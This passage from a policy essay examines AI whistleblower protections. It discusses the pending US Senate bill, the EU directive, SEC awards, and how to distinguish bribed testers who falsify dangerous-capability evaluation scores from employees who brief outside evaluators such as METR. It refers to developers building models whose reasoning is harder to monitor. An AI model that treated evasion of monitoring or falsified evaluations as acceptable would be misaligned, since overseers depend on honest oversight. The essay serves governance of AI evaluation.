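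Under the bill, someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the labour secretary and could go to court if they had no final decision after 180 days. The remedies would include getting their old job back and double back pay with interest. An evaluator on $400,000 a year who won after 18 months out of work would get $1.2 million before interest, twice the $600,000 in lost pay. The bill borrows its burden of proof from aviation law. Once an employee showed that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the employer would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

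The two employees who warned executives about monitoring would have a fairly good claim to protection under the bill if the danger they described was specific enough. Korbak's and Balesni's internal warnings might also count, but their conversations with outside researchers would not, because the bill's list of recipients does not include outside evaluators or journalists. If the warnings did count, a court would have to examine OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, which the public cannot do. SB 53, which was already in force when OpenAI dismissed them, places a similar burden on the employer.

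The bill might still not fully protect markers who work for a data company. It defines the employer as whoever pays the worker, and protects reports to managers at that employer. If the second marker in the invented case told the data company that 20 successes were missing, the report would be protected, but it might not be if the marker told the developer's safety team, which most needs to know. The marker could go to a federal agency instead, but few people would take a dispute over 20 marks to the government. Congress could fix this by also protecting reports to the client whose model the worker is testing.

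The EU directive comes closest to covering everyone involved in a test. It protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true, whatever their motive. It generally protects them for going public only if the authorities have failed to act in time, the public is in imminent danger, or reporting to the authorities would be useless or invite retaliation. But the directive covers breaches of EU law, so it gives weaker protection to an employee worried about something the AI Act permits.

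The American bill is unlikely to pass soon. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both houses and are eager to investigate technology companies. Because the bill has Democratic sponsors, a new version could have a better chance of passing.

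Federal law already protects some whistleblowers from liability for disclosing trade secrets. Employees and contractors are protected if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They aren't protected if they disclose the same information to METR or a newspaper.

### Lawful money from outside

Whistleblowers can lawfully receive money or help from outsiders without telling their employer, so a developer that treated every such benefit as a bribe would punish people for reporting wrongdoing.

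The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which has sued the Google engineer Spagnuolo over his bets, runs a similar programme. If the contractor had reported the trader and the trader had paid $2 million in sanctions, the contractor would have received $200,000 to $600,000, at least four times the $50,000 bribe. But the trader made only $250,000, so the sanctions might not have exceeded $1 million, and in that case the contractor would have received nothing. Whistleblowers can apply anonymously through a lawyer, so their employer may never find out.

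The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over fraud involving federal money and keep part of what they recover. *Grassley Celebrates National Whistleblower Appreciation Day* (2026), from Chuck Grassley's office, reports that recoveries under the act have totaled about $85 billion since Congress strengthened it in 1986. The act could apply if a developer used a score it knew was false to sell a model to a federal agency. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not create its own award.

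The trader offering a bribe pays for a score of 20% whether or not it is true, but the government pays a whistleblower award only if the information is strong enough to win a case. Someone convicted of a crime connected with that case cannot collect, so an insider couldn't safely falsify a test and then claim an award for reporting it.

Organisations such as the Government Accountability Project, which has endorsed Grassley's bill, give whistleblowers legal advice. A free legal defence could easily be worth more than the trader's bribe, and the employee has good reason to hide it, but it isn't a bribe if it doesn't depend on what the employee reports. A group that offered money for each confidential document, or paid only for reports that condemned a particular developer, would be much harder to defend. A rule that required staff to declare every outside benefit would force whistleblowers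 to reveal that they had consulted a lawyer, so it should exempt legal help and government awards.

People move between developers and evaluators because few others have the right skills. But a job can also be a reward for a leak, as it was for Cynthia Holder, who leaked a document to KPMG while she worked for its regulator. Suppose a developer's employee briefs METR in March and joins it in September. In both cases the job follows the disclosure, so the purpose of the disclosure matters. Holder secretly helped KPMG evade an inspection, whereas the employee helped an evaluator with a review that the developer had agreed to.

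The best safeguard is to make people declare job talks while they are happening and stop working with the prospective employer until the talks end. US federal officials already have to do this. An outright ban would be worse, because it would discourage skilled people from becoming evaluators.

### Where to draw the line

Four possible tests separate a bribed insider from a whistleblower, and none of them works alone.

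| Test | Bribed tester | Leaker | Employee briefing an evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the person alter a result? | Yes | No | No |
| Did they take a hidden payment? | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely, unless legal help counts |
| Who received the information? | The employer, in a false report | The press, a trader or a rival | An evaluator, with or without approval |
| Did they reasonably believe it was true? | No | Usually | Usually |

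The clearest test is whether someone altered a result, because investigators can compare the marks with the transcripts without guessing at loyalties. The test also applies to people with good motives. Suppose an employee is convinced that a model is dangerous and reports a score of 30% when the true figure is 20%. Nobody has paid them, and they may be right about the model, but the developer and the public have still received a false result. Whistleblower law would not protect the employee, because it covers people who provide information they reasonably believe, and the employee knows the score is false.

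This test doesn't cover disclosures, though, because an insider who sells a trader the true score four days before a release hasn't altered anything. A reasonable belief that the information is true doesn't distinguish that insider from a whistleblower either, since the trader paid for the score because it was true. The recipient does distinguish them, because a regulator can do something about the danger, unlike a trader, who can only exploit the information.

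Journalists are the hardest recipients to classify. The source of the Astra story may have wanted the public to know that a new model would be harder to monitor, but disclosing the technique could also have helped rivals copy it. The EU protects disclosures to the press mainly when official routes have failed. This seems a reasonable compromise, but it depends on those routes working well.

A hidden payment is useful evidence of wrongdoing, but it shouldn't be the test. A test based on hidden payments would catch the contractor and also an employee who got free legal help, and it would miss the unpaid employee who inflated the score. Declaring a payment doesn't make it harmless, because an evaluator that openly depends on a developer for business may still be lenient. Investigators learn more by asking whether the money depended on a particular result.

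A good-faith requirement invites companies to attack a whistleblower's character. Someone who dislikes their manager, hopes for an award or is about to change jobs may still be telling the truth. It would be safer to ask whether they had reasonable grounds to believe the report, as the EU directive and the Senate bill do. A tester who submits a score they know is false would not meet that standard, whatever they say about their motives.

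Together, the tests suggest two separate rules. A ban on tampering should apply to anyone who knowingly falsifies a result, paid or unpaid, but never to the disclosure of a true one. Confidentiality rules should govern disclosures, and protection should depend on who received the information and whether the employee had reasonable grounds for concern. Payment would matter mainly as evidence and in setting the penalty.

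US nuclear regulation already makes a similar distinction between misconduct and whistleblowing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission prohibits deliberate misconduct, and a separate rule forbids plants and their contractors to retaliate against staff who raise safety concerns. That protection does not extend to workers who deliberately cause a violation without their employer's direction. Under a similar rule for AI evaluations, a marker bribed to falsify results couldn't escape dismissal by filing a safety complaint first.

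### What companies and staff object to

The companies' main objection is that protected conversations with evaluators could leak their designs. During METR's inquiry at OpenAI, Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access, the Journal reported. Under Anthropic's written rule for the METR researchers it admitted in October, staff should share information with them, except in categories the company considers especially likely to leak, such as model architectures.

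A rule like Anthropic's is clear to employees, but it can exclude the subject that worries them. The OpenAI researchers were concerned about architectures that make a model's reasoning harder to read. Under Anthropic's rule, someone with that concern would apparently have to take the details to a manager or a regulator.

Evidence of tampering rarely reveals a developer's secrets. To show that the contractor hid 20 successes, a colleague needs the answers, the marks and the marking guide. None of these reveals how the developer built the model, although the answers to a dangerous-capability test may be dangerous to publish. A developer could therefore let any employee or contractor give its embedded assessors evidence of a falsified result without prior approval, and lose few secrets.

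Companies also worry that staff will skip internal channels. The US Chamber of Commerce raised this objection when the SEC wrote the rules for its whistleblower awards in 2011. The SEC responded by giving people who report internally first 120 days to report to the SEC without losing their place in the queue for an award. An award scheme for AI could copy this, with a shorter period if a model is about to be released.

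The researchers say the boundaries were unclear and the penalty sudden. In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, they asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Balesni says he removed company secrets from a proposal before sending it to Greenblatt and had permission to speak to him. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Records of written permission for each contact would have protected the researchers if that is true, and OpenAI if it isn't.

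Wang fears that employees will now be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research may add to that fear. According to thezvi, it limits whom Apollo may talk to and bars the team from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it also means that Apollo can't publish an employee's suspicion that a colleague falsified a score unless it can see the transcripts. Access to the transcripts therefore matters as much as freedom to talk.

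Staff also have good reason to resist searches of their personal phones. A search for evidence of a bribe may also expose conversations with a lawyer or a regulator, and people who expect a search will delete innocent messages along with incriminating ones. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. A developer that suspects tampering can begin by having someone else re-mark the answers, which doesn't require searching anyone's phone, and leave private messages and bank records to the police. If it dismisses the person, it should give the reasons in writing and let someone outside the chain of command review them.
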